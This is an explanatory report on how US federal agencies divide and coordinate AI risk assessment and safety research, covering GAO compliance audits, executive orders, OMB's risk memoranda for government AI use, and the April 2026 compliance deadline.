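# Coordination among US federal agencies on AI risk assessment and safety research

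## Which federal bodies deal with AI risk, and how their coordination is judged

Many US federal agencies share the work of assessing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and funding research to make it safer, and no single agency is in charge. White House offices write rules for the government's own use of AI, a small center in the Commerce Department tests companies' models, and the National Science Foundation funds university research. Interagency coordination means the ways these bodies divide work, share information or act on a common plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treats "coordination", "cooperation" and "collaboration" as one thing because no commonly accepted definitions distinguish them, as it explains in *Government Performance Management* (2023).

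### Who does what

Two White House offices have the widest reach. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates research across agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for agencies and assembles the president's budget. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda, and found 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025. OMB was responsible for 15 of them. The report also identified ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work.

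The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary technical standards and guides for companies. Its best-known guide for AI is the Risk Management Framework, which covers how to find and reduce the risks of an AI system. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

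Other agencies have knowledge that a standards institute lacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers get into networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, defend their networks. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. All three belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to test models for national security risks, and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories take part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

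Energy looks for dangers in AI, but it also does a great deal of capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the largest recent example, the Genesis Mission. President Trump told the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform to speed up scientific discovery. NIST, which also looks for dangers in AI, joined the mission in August 2026 with two efforts run through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

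The National Science Foundation (NSF) mainly provides funding. By law, it runs a grant program for a network of AI research institutes, and it manages scholarships that bring AI graduates into government jobs.

### Three tasks behind one phrase

"AI risk" in a federal document can refer to three quite different jobs.

The most familiar kind of work is assessing risks in the government's own use of AI. A benefits office that uses software to flag fraud may cut off someone who did nothing wrong, and it must check for that risk before relying on the software. OMB's memoranda govern this work and, among other things, require each agency to list its uses of AI every year and have a chief AI officer. The government has the most control here because it runs the systems and can switch them off.

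It is harder to assess the risks to society from AI that companies make. Federal testers may need to find out whether a model that anyone can buy would help a novice produce a pathogen or break into a power company's network. They depend largely on the access that the model's developer chooses to give. Very little of the 2025 rulebook dealt with such assessments. GAO's agency-by-agency summary of the 94 requirements covers inventories, training, procurement, research and the NIST framework, but lists no duty to test companies' models for dangerous capabilities.

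NSF, the Energy Department and the Defense Department can all fund AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, and to measure whether they are. OSTP coordinates, and OMB puts the funding requests into the budget. Spending on this research is hard to count because one agency might classify a grant for a more accurate medical model as safety research, while another might classify it as capability research. GAO found the same difficulty at the Energy Department office that cleans up nuclear waste. The office had no common definition of "research and development" across its 16 sites, so each site interpreted the term differently, and the office could not be sure that it was collecting consistent information.

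People who treat these jobs as the same tend to overestimate how much the government knows. A department can meet all of OMB's requirements for its own chatbots without knowing whether the underlying model would help someone write malware.

### What can make agencies act together

A statute is the most binding basis for coordination among agencies. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, and only Congress can repeal it, though many statutes have an end date. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires the president to plan AI research across agencies until January 2031.

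An executive order is a written directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. It takes effect quickly and can set deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks in the June 2, 2026 order on advanced AI, with a lead agency and due date for each. Some were due in just 30 days. But an order cannot override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided, and the next president can cancel it. On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order, which had placed more than 100 AI requirements on agencies.

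OMB memoranda turn laws and executive orders into working instructions that bind the agencies they cover. OMB also assembles the agencies' budgets, which gives it leverage over them. But the memoranda are easy to replace. The March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI lasted about a year before OMB issued a new one. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to update its guidance every two years until April 2037, though each administration decides most of the content.

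Committees and task forces are weaker because their members keep their own legal powers and superiors, and the chair usually cannot give them orders. A memorandum of understanding, which is a written agreement between agencies about who will do what, depends on the goodwill of the signatories, who can usually withdraw. GAO still thinks well of these agreements because, in its view, they keep a joint effort consistent when its leaders change.

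Whether agencies carry out a joint plan can depend on funding. Congress mostly appropriates money agency by agency, so each partner must find its own share or the agencies must have a lawful way to pool funds. GAO's checklist for joint efforts includes whether the law permits interagency funding.

### Three names for one center, and a new name for AI

CAISI has been through two changes of name in a short life:

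- **November 2023:** the Commerce Department, under President Biden, announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- **June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **Autumn 2026:** it becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appears in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request of November 24 for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

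The latest name comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, in which President Trump told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order requires the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. The order gives SI the same definition that AI already has in US law. It also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the statutory one.

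Agencies quickly adopted the term "super intelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the next afternoon, though it still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) draws on internal documents and meeting recordings to describe a similar rush at NASA, where some employees had concerns.

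The new term is awkward for anyone who follows AI risk, because researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical or future system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The order applies the term to all AI, and GAO's list of everyday AI includes spam filters. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the label "more aspirational than accurate". The change also makes federal terminology inconsistent, since documents from before and after the order use different words for the same thing, and statutes and older contracts will still use the term "AI".

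### Who reviews the work

GAO is the reviewer with the most access. Its auditors interview officials, read internal documents, compare what they find with a law or a list of good practices, and send the agency a draft for comment. They then publish a report, usually with recommendations, and track for years whether the agency acts on them, but they cannot force it to. The Energy office with no definition of research and development agreed in 2021 that it should write one, but still had not by February 2023. Officials can also decline to meet the auditors, as those at OMB and OSTP did during the 2025 review of AI requirements. OSTP sent written feedback, and OMB did not respond when GAO asked for comments on the draft.

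Advisory committees bring in people from outside government. The National AI Advisory Committee draws its members from universities, companies, nonprofits and civil society, and its duties include assessing how well the government manages and coordinates its AI initiative. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology covers a broader range of subjects. Both report to the people whose work they assess, so they are more useful as a source of ideas than as a check on that work.

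Research institutes and policy groups, such as the Federation of American Scientists, have more freedom but less access. They work mainly from public documents and interviews, so they have little evidence when an agency stops publishing. Some of what the public knows about CAISSI in late 2026 comes from former officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### GAO's eight practices

The most systematic standard for judging this coordination is the list of eight practices in GAO's 2023 report. GAO updated a 2012 list by reviewing academic work published since 2017, interviewing nine specialists and six senior officials who had won a presidential award, and analyzing 58 of its own earlier reports. This was a careful way to collect experience, much of it GAO's own, but GAO did not compare matched groups of agencies that did and did not follow the practices. The list is therefore better for identifying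 where a joint effort is likely to go wrong than for predicting how much fixing the problem would help.

| Practice | What GAO asks | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Do the partners agree on short-term and long-term goals, and revisit them? | President Biden's 2023 order sought safe and responsible use of AI; President Trump's of January 2025 sought to remove barriers to American leadership in it. |
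| Ensure accountability | Can anyone track progress, and does joint work count in staff appraisals? | The June 2026 order sets lead agencies and due dates, which the Congressional Research Service lists task by task. |
| Bridge organizational cultures | Do the agencies have trust, compatible procedures and shared terms? | The renaming order prescribes one term for every agency and keeps the definition in statute. |
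| Identify and sustain leadership | Is there a lead, and will the leadership last? | CAISI lost two directors in 2026, the first within days of his hiring, as ABC News reported. |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Who does what, and how do the partners decide? | Energy leads the Genesis Mission, and NIST runs two efforts within it. |
| Include relevant participants | Is everyone with a stake and the right skills in the room? | The TRAINS Taskforce had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, by NIST's count. |
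| Leverage resources and information | Where will staff, money and data come from? | Departments lend staff to the National AI Initiative Office, a coordinating office inside OSTP. |
| Develop and update written guidance and agreements | Is the arrangement on paper, and does someone keep it current? | The AI in Government Act obliges OMB to renew its AI guidance every two years. |

The examples show agencies following the practices or struggling to follow them. Success on one practice is weak evidence of good coordination, since agencies can share a vocabulary but have no leader. Agencies could also follow all eight practices and still misjudge a dangerous model, because the list measures how agencies work together, not how well they assess risk.

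GAO takes no side on whether one agency should be in charge, the question that comes up most often with AI. A single leader makes it clear who is accountable and speeds up decisions, while shared leadership gives more agencies a reason to take part. GAO found that leaders with a direct line to the president or Congress have more influence over other agencies, and that turnover among leaders weakens any arrangement. The Select Committee on AI, a White House body that advises on research priorities, has shared leadership by design. The director of OSTP co-chairs it with an official from Commerce, NSF or Energy, and the second co-chair changes every year.

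## Audits of compliance with federal AI orders, 2019 to 2025

Reviewers checked several times between 2022 and 2025 whether agencies had done what laws and presidents told them to do on AI, which is a simple test of how well the agencies work together. Their results varied widely. One team could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements it checked, while a later audit found that agencies had met all 13 of the requirements it picked. Much of the difference comes from which requirements the reviewers chose and what they accepted as proof.

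### The Stanford review of 2022

In December 2022, three researchers at Stanford University published a review of two executive orders and a law that they treated as pillars of US AI strategy. President Trump's order of February 2019 made AI a priority for agencies that fund or carry out research. His order of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to list their uses. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed the same month, required OMB to advise agencies on buying and using AI.

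In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, the conference version of the review, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) split the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that each had been carried out. They could verify fewer than 40%. They also checked which of up to 220 agencies had published an inventory of their AI uses. Nearly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

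The team blamed weak state capacity, or the government's limited ability to carry out its own policies. They said agencies had too little senior leadership on AI and too few resources and technical staff.

An agency may have met a requirement that the team could not verify, for example by writing a plan and keeping it internal. This objection is weaker for the inventories, which agencies were supposed to publish. The explanation is harder to test than the finding, because public records can show that a document is missing but rarely show why.

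### GAO's audit of December 2023

GAO could request documents that the Stanford team could not see. Its audit, published that December, covered 23 large civilian agencies and tested 18 requirements drawn from the same three texts and an OMB memorandum on regulating AI (GAO, 2023). Six applied to offices with government-wide responsibilities and 12 to individual agencies. Ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

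Many of the inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 current and planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information for every entry. Nine agencies included 277 research projects that they had been instructed to leave out. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave one system's stage of development as "FDA approved", which was not among the choices. Its officials said none of the choices fit and the form had no "other" box.

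Some of these errors therefore came from the form. Others probably arose because two federal statutes define AI differently and several agencies had their own definitions.

An agency needs an inventory of its AI systems before it can assess their risks. Each system's stage of development is especially important because a system already in use can cause harm now. Agencies reported that they were using AI in only about 200 cases, and they gave no stage for 346 entries. The inventories also went out of date quickly. At 11 agencies that GAO reviewed later, reported uses almost doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282.

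The audit also attributed some agencies' failures to OMB and OSTP. OMB had still not issued the guidance that the AI in Government Act required, so agencies could not write the plans that depended on it. The February 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers over AI to review those powers and send OMB a plan. OSTP and the Select Committee on AI were to decide which agencies this covered. OSTP never told the agencies which of them it had designated, so an agency could miss the requirement without knowing that it applied.

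GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Sorted by subject, they show where the work stalled:

| What GAO recommended | Number | Carried out by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the agency's inventory of AI uses | 15 | 0 |
| Plan how to bring each AI system into line with the December 2020 order, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
| Review the agency's legal powers over AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
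| Finish a government-wide task (OMB, OSTP and the Office of Personnel Management) | 6 | 3 |

The ten recommendations in the second row relate most directly to risk, because in them GAO asks agencies to check each system against a standard and stop using any that fail. None of the ten agencies had satisfied GAO by July 2025.

The number of implemented recommendations had already reached four by August 2024 and did not rise for nearly a year. One of the four required no new action from OMB. GAO had asked it to publish a schedule for its AI guidance, and OMB replied that President Biden's October 2023 order already contained one. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation, six months before President Trump rescinded the order.

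The tally probably makes agencies look less active than they were. GAO closes a recommendation only when it sees proof, and the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, said it had updated its inventory but did not supply a copy. The Treasury said it would fix its inventory once OMB published final instructions, and the State Department gave a similar answer. OSTP, by contrast, rejected its recommendation outright.

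### How Executive Order 14110 coordinated agencies

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was a much more detailed attempt to coordinate agencies. It set more than 100 tasks under eight broad goals, including safety and security, workers' interests, and American leadership abroad. It assigned each task to an office, and many tasks had deadlines between 30 and 540 days after the order.

Some tasks depended on others. For instance, OMB had to issue guidance on the use of AI that required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and defined the officer's duties. A late start by OMB would have delayed the other agencies, as it had under the 2020 act, but this time OMB had a deadline and the White House was monitoring its progress.

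The order also created forums where officials could settle problems. The White House AI Council, which brought together top officials from many departments, met about every four to six weeks, according to officials GAO interviewed. A task force on hiring met weekly at first and then monthly. OMB chaired a council of agencies' chief AI officers, with OSTP's director as vice chair, and first convened it in December 2023. The White House chief of staff's office coordinated the whole effort.

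On paper, this design addressed both of the Stanford team's complaints: it put senior people in charge and included a push to hire technical staff. The White House expected to hire at least 100 people for AI work by the summer of 2024.

GAO's follow-up audit of September 2024 found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it examined. This was much better than the 2023 results, but GAO had chosen requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the management of AI or the hiring of AI staff across government, and had clear deliverables. Such tasks are easier to finish and check. Two of the 13 only required officials to "consider" something, such as giving AI projects priority for funding.

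A rating of "fully implemented" could also cover work finished late. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, had until January 2024 to publish a framework for deciding which new technologies should go first through security review for cloud services. It finished on June 27, 2024, but still received the rating because GAO was assessing progress as of June.

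All 13 requirements came from the parts of the order on hiring, implementation and managing federal AI, and none came from its section on safety and security. The audit is therefore good evidence that the White House could get agencies to set up councils and issue guidance on a schedule, but it doesn't show how well agencies assessed the dangers of AI.

Congress told OMB in December 2020 to write guidance on AI, and OMB had not done so three years later. Under Executive Order 14110, it issued the guidance in five months. The order was not the only reason, because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and made AI a priority across Washington. But the case suggests that a deadline and an interested White House can matter more than the legal rank of the instruction.

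### What the revocation ended and what it left

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, about three months before its last deadlines, so agencies no longer had to finish its remaining tasks. The rescission also ended the common timetable, which had been the easiest way to see which agencies were late. GAO listed the White House AI Council among the main coordinating bodies in 2024 but not in 2025.

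Many of the agencies' duties survived, because the order was only one source of them. The AI in Government Act and the National AI Initiative Act, both passed in 2020, still applied, as did President Trump's own orders of 2019 and 2020. OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI stayed in place until April 2025, when OMB replaced it with a version that kept the inventories and the chief AI officers.

President Biden's order created the chief AI officers' council, and the order's revocation removed the council's legal basis. OMB's April 2025 memorandum then required OMB to convene such a council within 90 days and set it to last five years.

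Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans for complying with OMB's guidance. It scored the plans against indicators based on OMB's template. OMB replaced the guidance within three months of the paper's release. Agencies then had until the end of September 2025 to publish new plans, so reviewers had to start again with the new plans.

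Frequent changes to instructions help agencies that are behind, because a department that has done little under one set could reasonably say it is waiting for the next.

### GAO's map of September 2025

GAO changed its approach in its September 2025 report, which describes what agencies have to do and who oversees them. The report makes no recommendations and does not test whether agencies have complied. OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors, so GAO described the White House's role using laws, charters, websites and OSTP's written comments.

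Of the 94 requirements in the report, 51 apply to federal agencies in general. Commerce and the National AI Advisory Committee share ten, and OSTP and its committees have nine. The rest belong to OMB, NSF, the General Services Administration and the president's office.

Some of these 94 duties overlap. The duty to keep an inventory of AI uses appears in at least three sources: the December 2020 order, a 2022 statute and OMB's April 2025 memorandum. The order exempts independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The memorandum includes them but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Officials must read the sources together to determine whether their agency has to keep an inventory and what to put in it.

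At least one requirement had no practical effect. The 2019 order requires the Select Committee on AI to advise the National Council for the American Worker, but OSTP told GAO that this council no longer exists. GAO kept the requirement on its list because the order was still in force.

The ten oversight and advisory groups were a similar mix of old and new:

| Group | Since | Its part in AI policy |
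|---|---|---|
| OSTP | 1976 | Advises the president and coordinates federal research |
| National Science and Technology Council | 1993 | Brings cabinet members together on science policy |
| Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI | 2016 | Carries out the Select Committee's work and spreads good practice |
| Select Committee on AI | 2018 | Sets priorities for AI research across agencies |
| Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise | 2018 | Coordinates research programs that serve several national goals |
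| AI R&D Interagency Working Group | 2018 | Coordinates AI research among 32 agencies |
| AI Center of Excellence, General Services Administration | 2019 | Helps agencies buy and use AI |
| National AI Initiative Office | 2021 | Supports the committees and answers questions about federal AI work |
| National AI Advisory Committee | 2022 | Gives the president outside advice on AI |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | 2025 (re-established) | Gives the president outside advice on science in general |

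In 2024 GAO had counted seven such bodies. The increase to ten reflects how GAO drew up the list. The four additions, OSTP, the machine learning subcommittee, the science enterprise committee and the Center of Excellence, had all existed for years, but GAO had not given them their own entries. The only real change was the loss of the White House AI Council. The list also leaves out the chief AI officers' council, even though the same report includes OMB's duty to convene it.

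### How the research committees fit together

Five of the ten groups belong to one structure for coordinating AI research, headed by the National Science and Technology Council. The council's members include the president, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and cabinet secretaries. They are too senior to compare individual research programs, so the council works through committees.

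The most important committee here is the Select Committee on AI, which the White House created in 2018. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required an interagency committee to coordinate AI research, and the White House rechartered the Select Committee in 2021 to meet that requirement. By law, the committee must write a strategic plan for AI research, update it at least every three years, and propose a joint research budget to OMB each year.

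The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI carries out the Select Committee's decisions, but it formally reports to the council's Committee on Technology. It was created two years before the Select Committee.

The AI R&D Interagency Working Group does most of the detailed comparison of research. It is part of a long-running federal program for coordinating research on computing and networks. Both the Select Committee and the subcommittee can assign it tasks.

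The National AI Initiative Office is the secretariat for the Select Committee and the National AI Advisory Committee. It is also the official point of contact for anyone with questions about federal AI research.

If NSF and the Energy Department both wanted to fund research on testing AI systems, their staff could discover the overlap in the working group and suggest how to divide the topic. The subcommittee could turn that suggestion into a proposal, and the Select Committee could put it into the strategic plan and the joint budget. OMB would then decide whether to include the money in the president's request, and Congress would decide whether to provide it. Nobody in this chain below the president could order either agency to give up its project.

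The mandates overlap. OSTP, the Select Committee and the working group are all responsible for coordinating federal AI research, and the science enterprise committee coordinates research more broadly. The subcommittee, the Initiative Office, the Center of Excellence and the chief AI officers' council all have some duty to spread knowledge about using AI. The two panels of outside advisers can both advise the president on AI.

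Several bodies have this duty, but that has not ensured that agencies learn from one another. OMB's 2025 guidance told the General Services Administration to build a shared online library about buying AI by October of that year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) still urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

### Which groups remain in late 2026

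GAO's list is current as of July 2025 and is based mainly on what each group is supposed to do. It may therefore include committees that stopped meeting long ago but still have valid charters.

OSTP is active in late 2026, as its director's work on defining "super intelligence" shows. The Select Committee, the Initiative Office and the National AI Advisory Committee have the strongest legal basis because the 2020 act requires a committee, an office and an outside panel of this kind. The Center of Excellence has the weakest basis because its mandate under the AI in Government Act was due to expire in December 2025, although the General Services Administration could continue similar work without that mandate.

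There is little public evidence about how often most of the groups meet or whether agencies act on their decisions. This matters because an active Select Committee with an up-to-date plan would be a strong coordinating body, but agencies would have to rely on informal contacts if the committee were inactive.

### Whether ten groups are too many

Half of the ten groups in the table are levels or supporting parts of a single structure, which an organization chart would show more clearly. The number of groups therefore does not establish that federal AI policy is badly coordinated.

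There is also a good case for specialized committees. Cabinet secretaries can settle disputes over priorities but do not have time to read grant proposals. Program managers can spot two agencies paying for the same study but cannot commit their departments' budgets. Outside advisers can criticize an administration more freely than its own officials can. A single committee doing all of this would probably split into subcommittees within a year.

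The case against overlapping mandates is that the few officials who understand AI may have to attend several committees' meetings, and small agencies have very few such officials. When four bodies share a job, each can assume that another is doing it. An agency can also take its proposal to whichever committee is most likely to approve it.

The audits give the second case less support than expected. In the clearest breakdowns GAO found in 2023, a single office was responsible for a task and did not complete it. Agencies were waiting for guidance from OMB and a list from OSTP. Adding or abolishing a committee would not have helped. President Biden's order then added three coordinating groups, and the agencies GAO checked met their requirements. That evidence is weaker because the tasks selected were easy, but it does not suggest that more groups made things worse.

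Responsibilities for AI were unclear even within the Defense Department, where a single secretary can give orders to everyone. GAO reported in March 2022 that the department's components were cooperating on AI without fully following good practices for collaboration, and recommended that the department finish guidance and agreements on who was responsible for what. The department accepted all seven of the audit's recommendations, but by August 2024 it had carried out only one, which was to agree on common terminology.

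Reviewers could test coordination better by following particular decisions than by counting groups. They could check whether two agencies paid for the same research without knowing it, whether departments received conflicting instructions, and how long agencies took to answer each other's requests. GAO came closest to this in its 2023 audit, which traced missing plans back to OMB and OSTP. Its 2025 report did not do this because its scope was limited to describing the requirements and the groups.

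## Risk rules for the government's own use of AI

OMB writes the only AI risk rules that nearly every agency must follow. In January 2023, NIST published a voluntary, general method for managing AI risk. OMB's memoranda require many of the same practices for the uses of AI most likely to hurt someone.

### NIST's voluntary method

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", an organization decides who is responsible for AI risk and which policies they must follow. Under "map", it sets out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms and tracking the results. "Manage" means deciding which risks to tackle first and what to do about each, which can include dropping the system. Staff repeat the work as the system or its setting changes.

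NIST's framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept, so two benefits offices could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same fraud detector. This flexibility suits a document that hospitals, banks and software firms all use, but it makes the framework weak as a common rule for government.

In July 2024 NIST published a companion document on risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as leaks of health data. Agencies told GAO that they drew on NIST's framework when they wrote their policies on generative AI.

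The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, GAO still cited the January 2023 edition when describing NIST's guidance. Removing these references would shorten the framework's list of harms but need not change its four functions.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

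OMB issued its first binding rules in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). The memorandum encouraged agencies to use the NIST framework and required them to follow a separate list of minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using any system that did not, though they could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. One commenter doubted that OMB could lawfully order agencies to stop using a system. OMB (2024) replied that the AI in Government Act supported the requirement.

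In January 2025, President Trump told OMB to revise the memorandum. The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, asylum decisions, hiring, and the detection of fraud in government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person checks every output.

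The two memoranda differ in several ways that matter to the people on the receiving end:

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Who may decide that a listed use does not count | Only the chief AI officer, who had to document a risk assessment and tell OMB within 30 days | "An appropriate agency official", who must tell the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
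| Unequal results | Agencies had to test rights-impacting AI for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Agencies must assess effects on civil rights and describe planned steps against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice | Agencies had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them | No such duty |
| Opting out | Agencies had to offer a human alternative where practicable, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible |
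| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if the pilot is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it |

The change in who classifies a use may matter most, because an agency that decides a use is not high-impact can skip every minimum practice. But most of the structure stayed the same. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses the similarities between the administrations. The Federation of American Scientists also finds similarities between the two memoranda but describes the newer one as more flexible and more dependent on agencies' own choices.

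### How the rules apply to a fraud detector

Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a model that flags claims for possible fraud. The agency must add the model to its inventory of AI uses and decide whether the use is high-impact. Fraud detection is on OMB's list. If a flag is enough to suspend someone's payments, the model is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If investigators treat the flag as one hint among many, an official could argue in writing that the use falls outside the definition. The agency would then have to publish a summary of that decision, as far as the law allows.

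Assuming the use is high-impact, the agency has to carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Staff test the model before using it, in conditions close to real ones. If the vendor won't share its code or data, they can send the model sample claims and study the answers.
2. They write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who had no part in developing the model reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
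3. They monitor the model in use, looking for harm and for changes in the claims it receives.
4. They train the caseworkers who will read the flags.
5. They provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the damage from a mistake.
6. They give claimants a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. An existing appeals process can serve.
7. They offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and use the comments in decisions about the model.

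Testing fraud-detection models matters a great deal because fraud is usually rare. If 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims would correctly flag 9,000 claims and wrongly flag 19,800. More than two-thirds of the flagged claims would be honest. A test on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims would not reveal this problem.

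If an agency cannot meet the practices, it must safely stop using the model unless its chief AI officer waives one or more of them for that specific system. To grant a waiver, the officer must find that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers must be recertified every year. The officer must report each one to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

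A claimant whom the model wrongly flagged would get little direct help from the memorandum. OMB notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a lawsuit would have to rest on some other law. The claimant might not know that AI was involved, because agencies no longer have a duty to notify. M-24-10 gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that required notice.

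### Chief AI officers and their council

Each agency's chief AI officer is responsible for these steps. The officer keeps the inventory, tracks high-impact uses, sets up the independent reviews and advises the head of the agency. Agencies may give the role to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. Large agencies must also have a governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official, with the chief AI officer as vice chair.

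The officers have to promote AI as well as police it. M-24-10 also combined these roles, which is practical because someone involved from the start of a project can improve it more easily. But an officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to see a borderline system as low-impact. The independent reviewer is a weak check on this because the reviewer works for the same agency.

The Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs, is responsible for coordinating AI use across agencies, helping them comply, and developing shared templates and technical resources. For example, several agencies could use a shared test for fraud detectors instead of each developing their own. The council's members include the chief AI officers of the 24 large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, and representatives of OSTP and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its mandate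 does not include overruling an agency that misclassifies a system.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3, 2026, the deadline for the minimum practices, and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The results ranged from reports of full compliance to no reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied and had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses already in operation. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department listed a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

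A NASA spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Commerce, Justice, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions.

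The Environmental Protection Agency removed a records management system from the high-impact category, and the Energy Department removed two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassification lets an agency skip the practices required for high-impact systems without a waiver, which may help explain why FedScoop found almost no waivers. The one it described, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document search tool from independent review even though the Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact.

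Agencies also use different methods to decide which systems are high-impact, and FedScoop found that the steps in their compliance plans varied in complexity. A count of high-impact uses is therefore a poor way to compare agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires a separate inventory entry for each high-impact use, but an agency creates that entry only if it has labeled the use high-impact.

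Agencies fill in the public inventories themselves, and the entries show only what paperwork they report. Veterans Affairs, for example, reported an impact assessment for a tool that helps doctors review colonoscopies, but an outsider cannot tell from the entry whether the assessment was any good.

### The case for lighter rules

The administration argues that too much caution was holding agencies back. When the White House (2025) announced the new policies, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said that agencies were falling further behind on AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Delay also harms people, such as a veteran who waits months for a claim that software could help settle in a week, and a list of AI failures does not include that harm. OMB kept the practices for high-impact uses, told agencies to match their effort to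 the risk, and let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept that risk.

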